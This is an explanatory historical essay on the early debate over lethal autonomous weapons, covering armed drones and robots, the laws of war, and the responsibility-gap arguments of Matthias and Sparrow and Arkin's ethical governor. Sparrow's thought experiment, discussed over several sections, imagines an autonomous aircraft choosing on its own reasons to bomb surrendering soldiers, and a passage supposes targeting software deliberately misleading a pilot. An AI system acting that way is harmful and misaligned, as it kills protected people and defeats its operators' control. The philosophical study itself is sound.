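# Ethical governors and responsibility gaps: the early debate over lethal robots

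## Armed robots and the laws of war in the mid-2000s

Roboticists, philosophers and military lawyers debated whether armies should use machines that choose whom to kill, most actively between about 2004 and 2012. Most writers now define an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Writers of the period also called it a "lethal autonomous robot" or a "killer robot". Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed giving such machines an "ethical governor", software that would check each lethal action against encoded rules and block unlawful ones. The philosopher Robert Sparrow objected that if such a machine committed a war crime, nobody could fairly be held responsible, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. In 2009 Sparrow and three colleagues founded the International Committee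 for Robot Arms Control to press for international limits, which governments have discussed in Geneva since 2014.

The people in this debate had particular machines and military plans in mind. They also took for granted a body of law and moral theory that military officers learn in training but most other people never encounter.

### The machines

The best-known armed robot of 2005 was the MQ-1 Predator, a propeller-driven aircraft that the US Air Force had flown on surveillance missions since 1995. The Air Force showed in 2001 that the Predator could fire Hellfire missiles, and the fleet passed 100,000 flight hours in October 2004, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Roadmap 2005-2030* (2005). Crews in the United States, working four-hour shifts, kept Predators over Afghanistan and Iraq nearly around the clock. The aircraft could steer itself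 along a route, but people decided when to shoot. *The grim reality of robots at war* (2008), by Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, recounts that when a Predator destroyed a car full of al-Qaida suspects in 2002, the pilots who made the decision were 7,000 miles away. Sharkey became one of the fiercest critics of autonomous weapons, but he held that remotely controlled machines carry "only the same ethical responsibilities as a traditional air strike".

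On the ground the nearest equivalent was SWORDS, a three-foot-high tracked robot with a machine gun. Army engineers adapted it from the TALON, a remote-controlled robot that bomb-disposal teams drove up to roadside bombs. The idea came from a deployed bomb-disposal unit that wanted to clear cave entrances, according to the project's conference slides, *Special Weapon Observation Reconnaissance Direct-Action System (SWORDS)*, and the project had about $2 million to spend. *Army's Veteran Bomb-Disposal Robot Now 'Packs Heat'* (Gilmore, 2006) reported that the version shown at that year's Washington Auto Show moved at up to 5 miles per hour, could carry rockets or grenade launchers instead of the machine gun, and was likely to go to Iraq within the year if field tests went well. By August 2007 three had arrived, each controlled by a soldier at a terminal, while a shortage of money held up 80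 more, according to *Rifle Robots Rigged and Ready* (2007). Nobody had yet reported their use in combat. Strange Horizons, a science fiction magazine and so a weaker source, reported that the Army cut the funding almost as soon as the robots arrived and never let them fire.

Neither machine picked its own targets, but the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, or LOCAAS, was meant to. *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) described it as a small turbine-powered munition that would search 33 square miles with laser radar, identify missile launchers, air-defence systems or armoured vehicles, and attack them. The munition would also select one of three warhead configurations to suit the kind of target. The person who launched it would know the area and the type of target but could not know which vehicle it would hit. The Air Force never fielded LOCAAS, but for years it was the debate's clearest example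 of a weapon designed to find and select its own targets.

The Office of the Secretary of Defense counted a machine as an unmanned aircraft only if it was designed to return at the end of its flight. Pentagon drone statistics therefore left out cruise missiles and similar munitions, including the weapons with the most autonomy in choosing targets.

The largest plan of the period was the Army's Future Combat Systems programme, whose cost Sharkey put at US$230 billion. The Army wanted to replace its main battle tank with a network of lighter vehicles that a C-130 transport plane could carry anywhere in the world. Many, perhaps all, would be able to operate without a crew. Robot scouts would go ahead of them, and robot aircraft and artillery would support them. Journalists called it a "robot army", and Sparrow thought the description reasonable. The Defense Department cancelled the programme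 in 2009.

Congress had encouraged all this in Section 220 of *Public Law 106–398*, the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2001, which both sides of the debate liked to cite. The section, which became law in October 2000, made it a "goal" of the armed forces that one-third of deep-strike aircraft be unmanned by 2010 and one-third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. It set aside $100 million for demonstration programmes. The goal was to field "unmanned, remotely controlled technology", though people sometimes cite the section as an order to build autonomous weapons. The ground target covered only vehicles that the Army bought through Future Combat Systems, and the Army missed it. Heidi Shyu, the Army's acquisition chief, called the target "pretty aggressive" and said it had proved too expensive and too technically difficult, as reported in Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet 'Specific'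 Roles, Official Says*.

The use of unmanned machines still grew quickly. By September 2004, coalition unmanned aircraft of some twenty types had flown more than 100,000 hours in Afghanistan and Iraq. Two years later the figure was almost 400,000, excluding hand-launched models, and ground robots had dealt with more than 11,000 roadside-bomb incidents, according to the Pentagon's *Unmanned Systems Roadmap 2007-2032*. Planners said the machines suited "dull, dirty, or dangerous" missions. Bomber crews had flown 30-hour round trips from Missouri to Serbia in 1999, and fatigue was their commanders' greatest concern. The capture of a U-2 spy pilot in 1960 ended manned flights over the Soviet Union, but the loss of seven unmanned spy aircraft over China between 1965 and 1971 went almost unnoticed.

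Critics worried about the next step in these plans, weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention. Such weapons had appeared in all the US roadmaps since the early 2000s, according to Altmann, Asaro and colleagues (2013) in *Armed military robots*, and no governments were discussing them with one another. Almost none were in use in Iraq or Afghanistan, so the debate was largely about future weapons.

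### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers describe the human role in terms of a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. A person is in the loop when the weapon cannot attack without that person's approval of each attack, as with the Predator. A person is on the loop when the weapon will attack unless that person stops it. The Phalanx gun on warships works this way in its automatic mode, tracking and firing at incoming missiles unless a sailor shuts it off. People are out of the loop when they play no part in individual attacks after launch, as with LOCAAS. In the mid-2000s most people spoke only of a "man in the loop", and "on the loop" spread later.

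When Sparrow asked the manager of Future Combat Systems in 2002 whether a human would approve every lethal decision, the officer quickly insisted that one would. Sparrow accepted that this would avoid the moral problem for some time, but he did not expect it to last. Missiles were getting faster and their guidance better, above all in air combat, and he thought life-or-death decisions would often have to be made faster than a human could make them. The radio link was also a weakness, because an enemy can jam it, hills and weather can interrupt it, and a successful attack on the communications network could disable a whole robot force at once. An aircraft that needs no link survives longer and flies further. Once one country had weapons that could fight without supervision, every other country would have a strong reason to follow.

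Pentagon planners had run into the same difficulties in particular missions. An aircraft that protects a strike force must destroy enemy air-defence radars and missile batteries that switch on without warning, and the Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated that it would have seconds to do so. The mission would therefore need either a very fast connection to a human operator or "high autonomy within the system" in applying the rules on when to fire. An aircraft that jams enemy radar can also block its own operators' commands, so the planners concluded that it would have to operate by itself while out of contact.

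These examples come from war against an enemy with radars, missiles and jammers, so they fit the wars of 2005 poorly. Insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan could do little to shoot down or jam a Predator, which could circle for hours while people argued over what its camera showed. The same planners also listed "protected positive control" of weapons on unmanned aircraft among their goals, and they did not expect jamming aircraft to operate entirely without crews in the foreseeable future. Sparrow was predicting where competition between well-equipped armies would lead, and the military's own analysis gave him some support. Labour costs also favoured greater autonomy, and Sharkey warned that a single soldier might one day start a large-scale robot attack by land and air.

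Sparrow added that a person can remain in the loop and still decide very little. He described research on fighter cockpits where software would combine radar and other data, then show the pilot icons marked as friend or foe. The pilot would pull the trigger, relying on a classification he had no time to check.

### The rules of war

Jus in bello, Latin for "justice in war", is the part of just war theory about how people fight. It is separate from jus ad bellum, which is about whether a state may go to war at all, so a soldier can fight justly for an aggressor or commit war crimes while defending his own country. The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, are the legal counterpart of jus in bello. States have written them down chiefly in the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907, the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and two Additional Protocols of 1977.

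Military necessity permits the force an army needs to defeat its enemy, provided that no other rule forbids it. A commander may kill enemy soldiers in their sleep or blow up a bridge that carries their supplies, but he may not burn a farm that has no bearing on the fighting. Lawyers reject the view that a sufficiently urgent need excuses breaches of the other rules.

Under the rule of discrimination, also called distinction, an attacker may aim only at combatants and military objects, not at civilians. Whether someone is a lawful target can change in a moment. A soldier who throws down his rifle and raises his hands is no longer one. A farmer who picks up the rifle and fires at a patrol loses his protection for as long as he takes part in the fighting. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive in relation to the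 concrete military advantage he expects.

Suppose an enemy crew parks a rocket launcher beside an apartment block where forty people live. The launcher is a military target, so a pilot who aims a bomb at it obeys the rule of discrimination, even if he foresees that the blast will bring down part of the building. Whether he may drop the bomb then depends on proportionality. If the crew is minutes away from firing on a crowded town, a commander could reasonably judge that stopping it justifies some civilian deaths. If the launcher has no rockets left and ground troops will capture it by evening, the advantage of destroying it is slight and the same deaths are excessive. If the pilot instead aims at the apartment block because the crew's families live there and he hopes their deaths will make the crew give up, he breaks the rule of discrimination, and no military gain can make the attack lawful.

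The example also shows that the rules would be hard to program for different reasons. Discrimination requires classifying what is in view, often from limited observations of behaviour. Proportionality requires forecasting the lives lost and the military gain, then comparing the two without a common unit. Whether an attack is proportionate depends on what the commander could reasonably expect at the time, so a correct count of the dead afterwards does not settle the question. Sharkey made the lack of a common unit one of his main objections, arguing that a robot had no quantitative measure for deciding objectively what suffering was disproportionate.

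Rules of engagement are a military's orders on when, where and against whom its members may use force. They can be stricter than the laws of war but cannot permit what those laws forbid. For example, the laws of war let a soldier shoot an enemy combatant on sight, but a peacekeeper's orders may allow him to fire only in self-defence. Commanders also change these orders from week to week for political reasons, so a robot that had to obey them would need regular updating.

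### Double effect and double intention

Proportionality rests on an older moral doctrine, double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. Under this doctrine, an act with a good effect and a foreseen bad one is permissible if it is not wrong in itself, if the person intends only the good effect, if the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and if the good is weighty enough to justify the bad. The pilot who bombs the loaded launcher can meet all four conditions, but the pilot who bombs the families cannot, because he uses their deaths to make the crew surrender.

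Michael Walzer, an American political theorist, argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that this is too lenient on soldiers. A bomber crew can truthfully say it did not want civilians to die even if it did nothing to protect them. Walzer therefore called for a "double intention", in which soldiers must aim at the military target and also try to reduce foreseeable harm to civilians, accepting risk to themselves in doing so. He took an example from a British soldier's First World War memoir. Soldiers clearing a French village threw bombs into cellars where Germans might be hiding, but shouted down first in case civilians were inside. The shout gave any German soldiers below a chance to come out shooting, and Walzer thought the men were right to take that risk. He recognised that there is a limit to the risk soldiers must bear, but gave no formula for finding it.

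Walzer's principle of double intention requires soldiers to try to reduce harm to civilians, even at some risk to themselves. A commander who sends a robot risks equipment instead of a life, so he can wait longer, go closer or give a warning. Arkin later drew on double intention in his design for the ethical governor.

### Machine ethics

Arkin's project also belonged to machine ethics, a small academic field that took shape around 2005 and tries to make machines consider morality in their decisions. Computer ethics, an older field, deals mostly with how people should use computers. The philosopher James Moor distinguished implicit ethical agents, which behave acceptably because their designers built in the right limits, from explicit ones, which represent moral principles and reason from them. An early program of the explicit kind followed utilitarianism. For each person an action would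 affect, it multiplied the intensity of the pleasure or displeasure by its duration and probability, then added up the results and chose the action with the highest total. Other researchers preferred a set of duties that can conflict, and tried to have the machine learn from experts' judgements how to rank them. They often started with medical dilemmas, since people broadly agree that the aim of medicine is the patient's health. Researchers in the field claimed that a machine could do the right thing and cite a sound principle for it, but not that anyone could hold it morally responsible, a distinction that mattered greatly in the debate over weapons. They thought moral responsibility would take something like consciousness and free will.

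## 2004–2007: The argument that nobody would be responsible for a robot's war crime

Two papers argued that when a robot did wrong, sometimes nobody would be to blame, neither the robot nor the people who had built or used it. Andreas Matthias, of the computing centre at the University of Kassel in Germany, made the argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004) about any machine that keeps learning after its owner has put it to work. His examples included elevators, a robot dog and software that diagnoses lung cancer. Three years later Sparrow, of Monash University in Australia, made a different argument about robots that commit war crimes. In *The Ethical Challenges of Military Robots* (2010), an interview, Sparrow said he had cared about military ethics since he began studying philosophy at 17, and that just war theory was a live political subject in Australia because its governments tended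 to follow the United States into wars.

### Control and the learning elevator

Matthias started from an ordinary idea of responsibility. When we call a person responsible for something, we expect her to be able to explain what she intended and believed, or we think others are right to resent, thank, blame or praise her for it. This is fair only if she had control. She must have known the relevant facts and been able to decide freely and to act differently.

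Responsibility for what a machine does depends on who controls it. The manufacturer specifies how the machine will behave, and an operator who uses it accordingly accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine departs from its specification, the manufacturer is responsible. A man who burns down his house while using a candle normally is to blame for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is to blame. Matthias thought the operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator, because it lets the operator predict what the machine will do.

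Matthias accepted that some losses are nobody's fault. He imagined a NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars by radio, with signals that take twenty minutes to arrive and a sandstorm blocking the view. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is to blame, and society bears the cost through taxes and insurance, as it does with other accidents. He worried that a growing number of machines cause harm that seems to be somebody's fault but isn't.

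One such machine was the adaptive elevator, which office towers were already using. Its software adjusts itself to the building's traffic to shorten waiting times, typically by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and favours those that work well. Suppose it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and missing his meeting costs a good deal of money. The manufacturer can point out that the elevator has changed its own settings since installation, so nobody at the factory could predict or control what it would do that morning. Matthias concluded that it would be unjust to blame the manufacturer for the delay. He treated selling such elevators without a proper warning as a separate charge, for which the manufacturer might be to blame.

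Matthias thought that finishing the training and freezing the software before sale would defeat the purpose of a controller that learns. In a tower with ninety floors and sixteen elevators, a week-long conference on one floor changes the traffic completely. A good controller starts leaving idle elevators at that floor and stops when the conference ends, which a frozen one cannot do. But the software can learn whether a new pattern works better only by trying it, and some trials will go badly. Even a more careful programmer could not have removed these errors, because they are part of how the machine works. A mathematical proof that the controller will eventually reach the best performance does not rule out mistakes along the way. Matthias also dismissed statistics, since any one elevator could still make an error even if 97 per cent of them run within 1 per cent of their best performance.

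He traced the programmer's loss of control through successive kinds of software:

- In a conventional program the programmer writes every instruction, so any error is his and he can find it.
- In an expert system, which draws conclusions from a stock of written rules, he no longer controls the order in which the computer applies the rules, though he can still read and correct them.
- A neural network stores what it has learned in a mass of numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so he can only test it from the outside. If the network goes on learning in use, the tests go out of date.
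- In genetic programming, a simulated process of evolution produces the program itself, and the programmer does not write the code at all.

With a machine that moves about on its own, the maker also may not learn of a fault until long afterwards. Matthias's examples of such machines included the targeting systems of military missiles, the only weapons he listed.

He also considered having a person check the machine's work. The lung cancer software, which looks for cancer cells in images of biopsies, was meant for places with no experienced pathologist, such as poor rural areas. If an expert were available to check each diagnosis, nobody would need the software. Other machines, such as the controller of a nuclear power plant, deal with too many variables too quickly for a person to follow.

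Matthias concluded that society must either give up machines of this kind or face a responsibility gap that traditional ways of assigning responsibility cannot close. He did not think giving them up was realistic, because planetary exploration, traffic control and automated diagnosis are too complicated for simple programs with fixed rules. He wrote that law and moral practice would have to deal with the gap, but he did not say how.

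Society already absorbs some losses that are nobody's fault, such as the vehicle lost in the sandstorm. It could absorb the cost of a missed meeting in the same way, through insurance, so the elevator case is less troubling than Matthias suggested. That response is much harder to accept when a machine has killed people deliberately, as in the kind of case Sparrow chose.

### The aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers

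Sparrow asked readers to imagine a pilotless aircraft, directed by sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons, clearly want to surrender and threaten nobody. The aircraft attacks in full knowledge of the situation, not because of a targeting error or confused orders, and it has reasons for doing so. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a military burden, or wants to frighten the troops who are watching, or is taking revenge for robots destroyed earlier in the battle. A human pilot who did the same would immediately face a war crimes charge.

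Sparrow explained in a note that the aircraft need not have any thought of revenge, an idea that sounds like science fiction. Its software might only weigh battlefield factors and produce an answer, which an observer would describe as a reason. Designers could plausibly give a weapon goals such as preserving friendly forces, damaging enemy morale and gathering information about new bombs, and in the wrong circumstances those goals could together lead it to commit a massacre. Sparrow also ruled out a malfunction, so the blame could not simply fall on whoever built or tested a faulty part.

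Sparrow meant more by "autonomous" than today's common definition requires. Many weapons described as autonomous in 2007 could only steer themselves or pursue a target after launch, and he thought they raised no new ethical questions. He had in mind machines that act for their own reasons, which would depend on internal states that work like beliefs, desires and values, and that can revise their beliefs based on experience. He took no position on how far any existing or future weapon would fit this description. Writers such as Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec were predicting machines that would match or exceed human abilities, and Sparrow asked what would follow if armies used them.

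His argument can be put in numbered steps:

1. It is wrong to use a weapon in war if, typically, nobody can justly be called to account for the deaths it causes.
2. It is unjust to blame a person for a decision that another agent made and that the person did not control.
3. A sufficiently autonomous weapon makes its own decisions about whom to attack, and neither its programmers nor the officer who sends it into battle controls those decisions.
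4. It is therefore unjust to blame the programmers or the officer for them.
5. An agent is morally responsible only if it makes sense to punish it, and it makes sense to punish only an agent that can suffer.
6. For the foreseeable future, no such weapon will be able to suffer in the way punishment requires.
7. The weapon is therefore not responsible either.
8. There is no other plausible candidate.

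The conclusion is that, for the foreseeable future, it would be wrong to use sufficiently autonomous weapons in war.

Sparrow wrote this argument as continuous prose and largely assumed there was no other candidate for responsibility. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) call it the "responsibility trilemma". They defend the use of killer robots but describe the trilemma as the most important argument against it.

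### Why someone must answer for deaths in war

Sparrow treated the requirement that someone be answerable as either part of jus in bello or a precondition for applying it. He meant moral and legal responsibility. A robot could cause deaths without being responsible for them in this sense, as a landslide can.

Sparrow's main reason was respect for the enemy. Soldiers may kill enemy soldiers, but he thought they owe them the acknowledgement that their lives matter enough for someone to take responsibility for ending them. Killing people without that acknowledgement treats them "like vermin". The families of the dead are also entitled to know who was responsible and why that person did it. Sparrow cited a 1972 essay on war and massacre by the American philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued that whatever we do to another person intentionally, we must aim at him as a person. Sparrow (2016) explained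 in *Robots and respect* that, on Nagel's view, even an attacker maintains a relationship with the people he attacks, because he has to decide whether they are combatants or have a right to be spared. If a machine makes that decision, it is not clear that anyone has this relationship with the dead.

Sparrow also had practical reasons. Applying the rule of discrimination requires identifying an attacker. Courts cannot prosecute war crimes if nobody can say who was responsible for them, and Sparrow expected this to have a disastrous effect on how armies fight. He could therefore appeal both to readers who think some acts are wrong whatever their results and to readers who judge acts by their consequences.

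The requirement allows for accidents. In any war, nobody is to blame for some deaths, and Sparrow regarded these as regrettable failures to live up to the ideal. He objected to weapons whose nature makes it typically impossible to hold anyone responsible, and suggested that this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines. Mines are usually criticized because they cannot tell a soldier from a child, but they can also be criticized because whoever lays one leaves to chance who dies.

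Whoever laid the mine and whoever ordered it laid are both answerable for using it. In a note, Sparrow accepted much the same point about weapons of mass destruction, saying that we hold their users responsible for all the deaths because they should have expected to kill civilians. Somebody would likewise be answerable for sending the robot aircraft into battle, so Sparrow's conclusion requires the stronger claim that someone must be answerable for the particular decision to bomb the surrendering soldiers.

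### The programmer and the officer

Nobody wanted the aircraft to do this, and Sparrow accepted that the programmers would be to blame if they had been negligent. But he gave two reasons why they might not be to blame. They may have warned the buyer that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case whoever sends it into battle anyway takes on the responsibility. More importantly, a machine that learns from its surroundings may make choices that depend more on its experience than on its original program. The programmers could then neither predict nor control the outcome, which is close to what Matthias said about the elevator. Sparrow compared blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving their care.

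Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, and Sparrow took this more seriously because they already do so with other weapons. An officer who orders an artillery bombardment knows that some shells land off target and accepts that risk, so he is responsible if a stray shell kills people he did not mean to hit. Sparrow conceded that if a robot's autonomy amounted only to unpredictability, the comparison might be close enough for the officer to remain responsible.

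Sparrow then argued that autonomy must mean more than unpredictability. Armies buy "smart" weapons because they expect them to hit the right targets more reliably. If autonomy meant only unpredictability, officers would have less reason to trust a more autonomous weapon, which is the opposite of what its supporters claim. These weapons are distinctive because they choose their own targets. Their orders influence what they do but don't determine it, and if a machine really makes the choice, Sparrow thought it unfair to blame the officer for it.

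If one shell in a hundred goes astray, and an autonomous aircraft attacks people it should have spared on one mission in a hundred, an officer who knows both figures takes the same risk with either weapon. If he is responsible for the deaths the shell causes but not for those the aircraft causes, the reason must be that with the aircraft another decision comes between his order and the deaths, whereas the shell is diverted only by wind or a worn barrel. Sparrow admitted that he could not fully explain this difference. He held that an autonomous machine *could* attack the wrong target in a sense that goes beyond chance, but he left that sense "somewhat mysterious" because explaining it would take a theory of free will.

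Sparrow also acknowledged in a note that other people can share some responsibility for an autonomous agent's actions, for example by assisting the agent or creating the circumstances in which it acts. The officer who launches the aircraft does both. But he claimed that the aircraft would still be the author of its own action, so the officer would not be responsible for the decision to bomb.

### Punishing a machine

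That leaves the aircraft itself. Sparrow noted that in a 1997 essay on HAL, the computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett had seriously defended the idea that a computer could be morally responsible. Sparrow's test was whether we can imagine punishing the machine. A murderer who escapes abroad is still guilty, he argued, because it would be appropriate to punish him if he were caught. But it makes no sense to call something guilty if we cannot imagine what punishing it would be.

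Sparrow considered several punishments. If a robot earned wages that it could spend on its own projects, the army could dock them. It could also lock the robot up, send electric shocks through the sensors that detect damage, or destroy it. Sparrow thought that these measures might satisfy people's desire for revenge but would count as punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that people found morally compelling. It would be no use telling a dead soldier's family that the robot was suffering because its gears needed oil, or because it could not go online to play chess. The suffering would have to be real enough that, if the robot turned out to be innocent, we would think we had seriously wronged it and owed it compensation.

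A machine that met this standard would be a person in the moral sense. It could answer for its crimes, but we would also have duties to it, and its death in battle would matter as much as a human soldier's. The army would then lose its main reason for sending robots, which was to avoid risking its own soldiers' lives. Sparrow did not believe that machines would ever meet the standard, but his argument required only that no existing or planned weapon came close. Even far greater tactical knowledge and speed than any human's would not give a robot the ability to suffer, which the standard required.

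The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* summarizes the argument in three steps: in a context as serious as war, it is unjust not to punish those who commit grave wrongs; nobody would deserve punishment for the wrongs of autonomous robots; so deploying them is unjust. Punishment has a larger role here than in Sparrow's paper, which uses it only to test whether a machine can be guilty. Many human war criminals are never punished, and Sparrow did not think this made their weapons impermissible.

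### Child soldiers and the space in between

Sparrow argued that the aircraft has too much autonomy for its commander to be responsible for its choices, but too little to be responsible for them itself. These claims might seem contradictory, since an agent that can make the decision instead of the officer must also be able to be blamed for it.

Sparrow answered that child soldiers are already in this position. They act on their own decisions, with far more autonomy than any robot he knew of, and their commanders do not fully control them. Yet the children are not morally responsible, because they cannot understand the full moral meaning of what they do, or how a punishment connects to the crime. When child armies fought in Angola and Liberia, he wrote, civilians died and nobody was responsible. He added in a note that this lack of responsibility is far from the main thing wrong with sending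 children to war.

Sparrow also used the comparison to separate autonomy from unreliability. Sending a child to assassinate a particular enemy might be more reliable than dropping a bomb from a great height. The child will probably kill the right person but might not, and he held that this possibility comes from the child's capacity to act for himself.

Sparrow described a range from tools to full moral agents, with fuzzy boundaries. Tools such as a rifle or a cruise missile have little or no autonomy, and if anyone is responsible for the harm they do, it is whoever used them. Full moral agents are responsible for their own actions and have moral claims on others. Children fall in between, and perhaps machines will one day. They have purposes of their own, so we can't simply attribute their actions to the people who set them in motion, but they are not developed enough as moral agents to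 take full responsibility. Sparrow thought that in practice we try to deny that this middle region exists by treating everything in it as either a tool or a responsible adult, and that the case of children shows how unconvincing this can be. He could easily imagine robots becoming autonomous enough to enter this region, but found it hard to imagine them becoming full moral agents.

Sparrow had different reasons for not holding children and robots responsible, however. A child can suffer, so a child could be guilty by the test he applied to the robot. He excused children because they lack moral understanding. The comparison therefore shows, as his argument required, that an agent can act for itself without being responsible, but it does not show that a machine could have purposes of its own as a child does.

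### Keeping a human in the loop

The simplest remedy would be to require a person to approve every attack. Sparrow expected the speed of combat and the weakness of radio links to eventually make this rule unworkable. He also argued that any good military reason to build a weapon that can choose its own targets is a reason to let it do so. Matthias had noticed the same problem with the cancer software, which was useful only where there was no expert to supervise it.

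Sparrow also doubted that human approval would always settle who was responsible. In one of his examples, a fighter pilot makes the final decision but relies on software to tell friend from foe. Sparrow asked whether we could hold the pilot responsible if the software was wrong, especially if it had misled him "deliberately". He raised the same worry about American missile defence, where a system might have to track dozens or hundreds of real and dummy warheads. Even if a person had to approve a counter-strike, they would be relying on the computer's data.

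In the cockpit case, too, Sparrow's problem arises only if the software's classification is a decision that belongs to the software and to none of the people behind it. A false radar echo can also mislead a pilot, but an investigator would then ask whether the manufacturer, the maintenance crew or the pilot was at fault.

If no human is in the loop, the army can still declare the officer responsible. Sparrow considered this the only possible solution, but objected that it might punish officers for actions they did not control. He therefore ended his paper with a dilemma: using the weapon is unfair to the people it may kill if no officer is responsible, and unfair to the officer if one is. This is somewhat weaker than the claim that nobody would be responsible, since Sparrow concedes that an army could always name someone and denies only that it could do so justly.

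### Unpredictability or agency

Sparrow's 2007 paper does not cite Matthias or use the phrase "responsibility gap". In 2016 Sparrow traced the phrase's use for autonomous weapons to Heather Roff, a scholar of the ethics of war who had drawn on Matthias's work. Using the phrase for both Sparrow's and Matthias's arguments makes them look more alike than they are.

Matthias's argument rests on unpredictability. If a machine changes its own behaviour in use, its maker and operator cannot foresee what it will do, so they lack control and are not responsible. The machine does not need intentions, and Matthias said it made no difference to his question whether artificial intelligence was "real" intelligence. Sparrow held that unpredictability alone would leave the officer responsible, as it does when shells go astray. He thought the officer was excused only if the machine had enough agency for the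 decision to be its own. A munition that learned to recognise tanks during a campaign could therefore create a responsibility gap on Matthias's account while having far less agency than Sparrow required.

Matthias and Sparrow also drew opposite practical lessons. Matthias thought society could not do without learning machines, so he wanted law and morality to adapt to them. Sparrow thought armies should do without autonomous weapons if nobody could justly answer for what they did. They differed because Sparrow believed an army owes it to the people it kills that someone be answerable for their deaths. The elevator case involves no such duty, since a society can decide to live with some delays that are nobody's fault.

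Sparrow's conclusion depends most heavily on that premise and on the premise that the weapon's decisions are its own. The requirement about suffering matters less, despite the space he gave it. He acknowledged that if punishment aims at reform, it may not have to hurt, so reprogramming a robot might count as punishment. But he could drop that requirement and still excuse the robot for the same reason as the child soldier, that it does not understand the moral meaning of what it does.

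Sparrow's argument depends on the premise that the weapon makes its own decisions. He wrote in 2007 that existing autonomous weapons were comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray, so by his own account the argument did not apply to anything an army then had. In *Robots and respect* he adopted a looser definition. A weapon counted as autonomous if it could identify and choose targets without human oversight and was complex enough that, even when it worked perfectly, some uncertainty remained about what it would attack and why. He suspected that the responsibility argument needed a "richer and more demanding" idea of autonomy, and he thought that some of the weapons then in development would have no agency and would simply carry out their commanders' intentions. Arkin had such weapons in mind when he proposed in 2009 that a person should accept responsibility before each mission.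 Philosophers have disputed since 2011 whether the responsibility gap exists.

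## 2006–2009: The US Army and Navy pay for robot ethics

In 2006, a year before Sparrow argued that armies should do without autonomous weapons, Arkin asked the US Army to fund research on how to make such weapons obey the laws of war. He had raised robot ethics at a meeting about the Army's future research, and he told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that he was surprised nobody laughed. The subject was still "a hard sell". The Army Research Office, which funds university science, gave him $300,000 over three years, far less than any of his earlier Defense Department grants. Arkin suggested that the sum might reflect the department's limited enthusiasm for the subject. The Navy paid a group in California for a broader study, which appeared while Arkin's project was still running.

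### Arkin's Army contract

Arkin had worked in robotics for nearly 25 years, with Defense Department money from the start, and had advised Sony for ten years on its robot dog, Aibo. In an interview with the Fondazione Bassetti, an Italian foundation, he explained what had turned him towards ethics. He had attended a workshop on robot ethics in San Remo, set up a university course on robots and society, and seen a video of an Apache helicopter crew attacking, from a mile or two away, suspected insurgents who were planting roadside bombs. Arkin thought the crew was right to kill the first two. Then it attacked another man. Citing the rules on wounded people, Arkin thought this came close to violating the Geneva Convention. He said no robot took part, "but it could have".

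The contract, number W911NF-06-1-0252, required Arkin to find out what soldiers, policymakers, robotics researchers and the public thought of robots that kill, and to build what he called an artificial "conscience", software that would keep a robot's actions within the laws of war and the rules of engagement. The plan was to run the survey in the first year, design the software in the second, and build and test it in the third. In his final report, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), Arkin wrote that such robots could perhaps act more humanely than people under severe stress. He also wanted the software to warn commanders about the ethical consequences of their tactics. The report's cover form gives the dates 1 July to 30 November 2006, but the end date is probably a mistake, because Arkin called it a three-year project and listed work that runs into 2009.

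The money covered a tenth of Arkin's time, half the time of each of three graduate students (Patrick Ulam, Alan Wagner and Lilia Moshkina) and about a third of the time of an undergraduate, Brittany Duncan. Besides the software, they produced a journal article, six conference papers, five technical reports, a position paper for a workshop and a book, published in May 2009. Arkin also gave 26 talks, which included a presentation for the Army Science Board's study of armed ground robots and an online seminar called "Bombs, Bonding and Bondage" for the United Methodist Church in Virginia.

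### The opinion survey

In *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*, Moshkina and Arkin (2007) compared attitudes to a human soldier, a robot under a soldier's control, and an autonomous robot that makes its own decisions, including decisions to kill. They asked respondents to assume that the robots would follow the same laws of war and code of conduct as soldiers. The survey therefore measured whether people would accept robots that obeyed the law, not whether they expected robots to break it.

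The researchers ran the survey online and could not afford to send it to a random sample. They advertised it in robotics newsletters, at conferences and in online discussion groups, and *The Economist*, *Der Spiegel* and *Military History Magazine* ran articles about it. They also e-mailed 268 state legislators in Georgia and Oregon, of whom 13 responded. By the time the survey closed in October 2007, 517 people had responded, 430 of them with answers complete enough to use.

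Of those 430 people, 89 per cent were men, 65 per cent were between 21 and 40, and only 5 per cent had no higher education. Ninety-five per cent felt positive about technology and 86 per cent about robots. More than half, 234, had done robotics research. The survey also included 127 people with military experience, 69 with policymaking experience and 116 with none of these backgrounds, whom it classed as the general public. Because 27 per cent of the roboticists had military experience and 16 per cent had policymaking experience, about half of the military group and more than half of the policymakers were also roboticists. This overlap makes differences between the groups hard to interpret.

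Moshkina and Arkin acknowledged that their sample was not representative of the population and treated most results as descriptive. They ran statistical tests only on the roboticists, whom they thought they had reached fairly well, though this group was also self-selected. Many people who quit the survey stopped at the first questions about using soldiers and robots in war, and Moshkina and Arkin suspected that the subject made them uncomfortable. If so, the survey probably lost some of the people most opposed to armed robots.

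Even so, most of the remaining respondents rejected killing by autonomous robots. Averaged over open warfare and covert operations, at home and abroad, 56 per cent disagreed with letting an autonomous robot take human life and 33 per cent agreed. By comparison, 56 per cent agreed with letting a robot under a soldier's control do so, and 68 per cent agreed for a human soldier. Support for autonomous robots was highest for open warfare on home territory, at 41 per cent, and lowest for covert operations on home territory, at 22 per cent.

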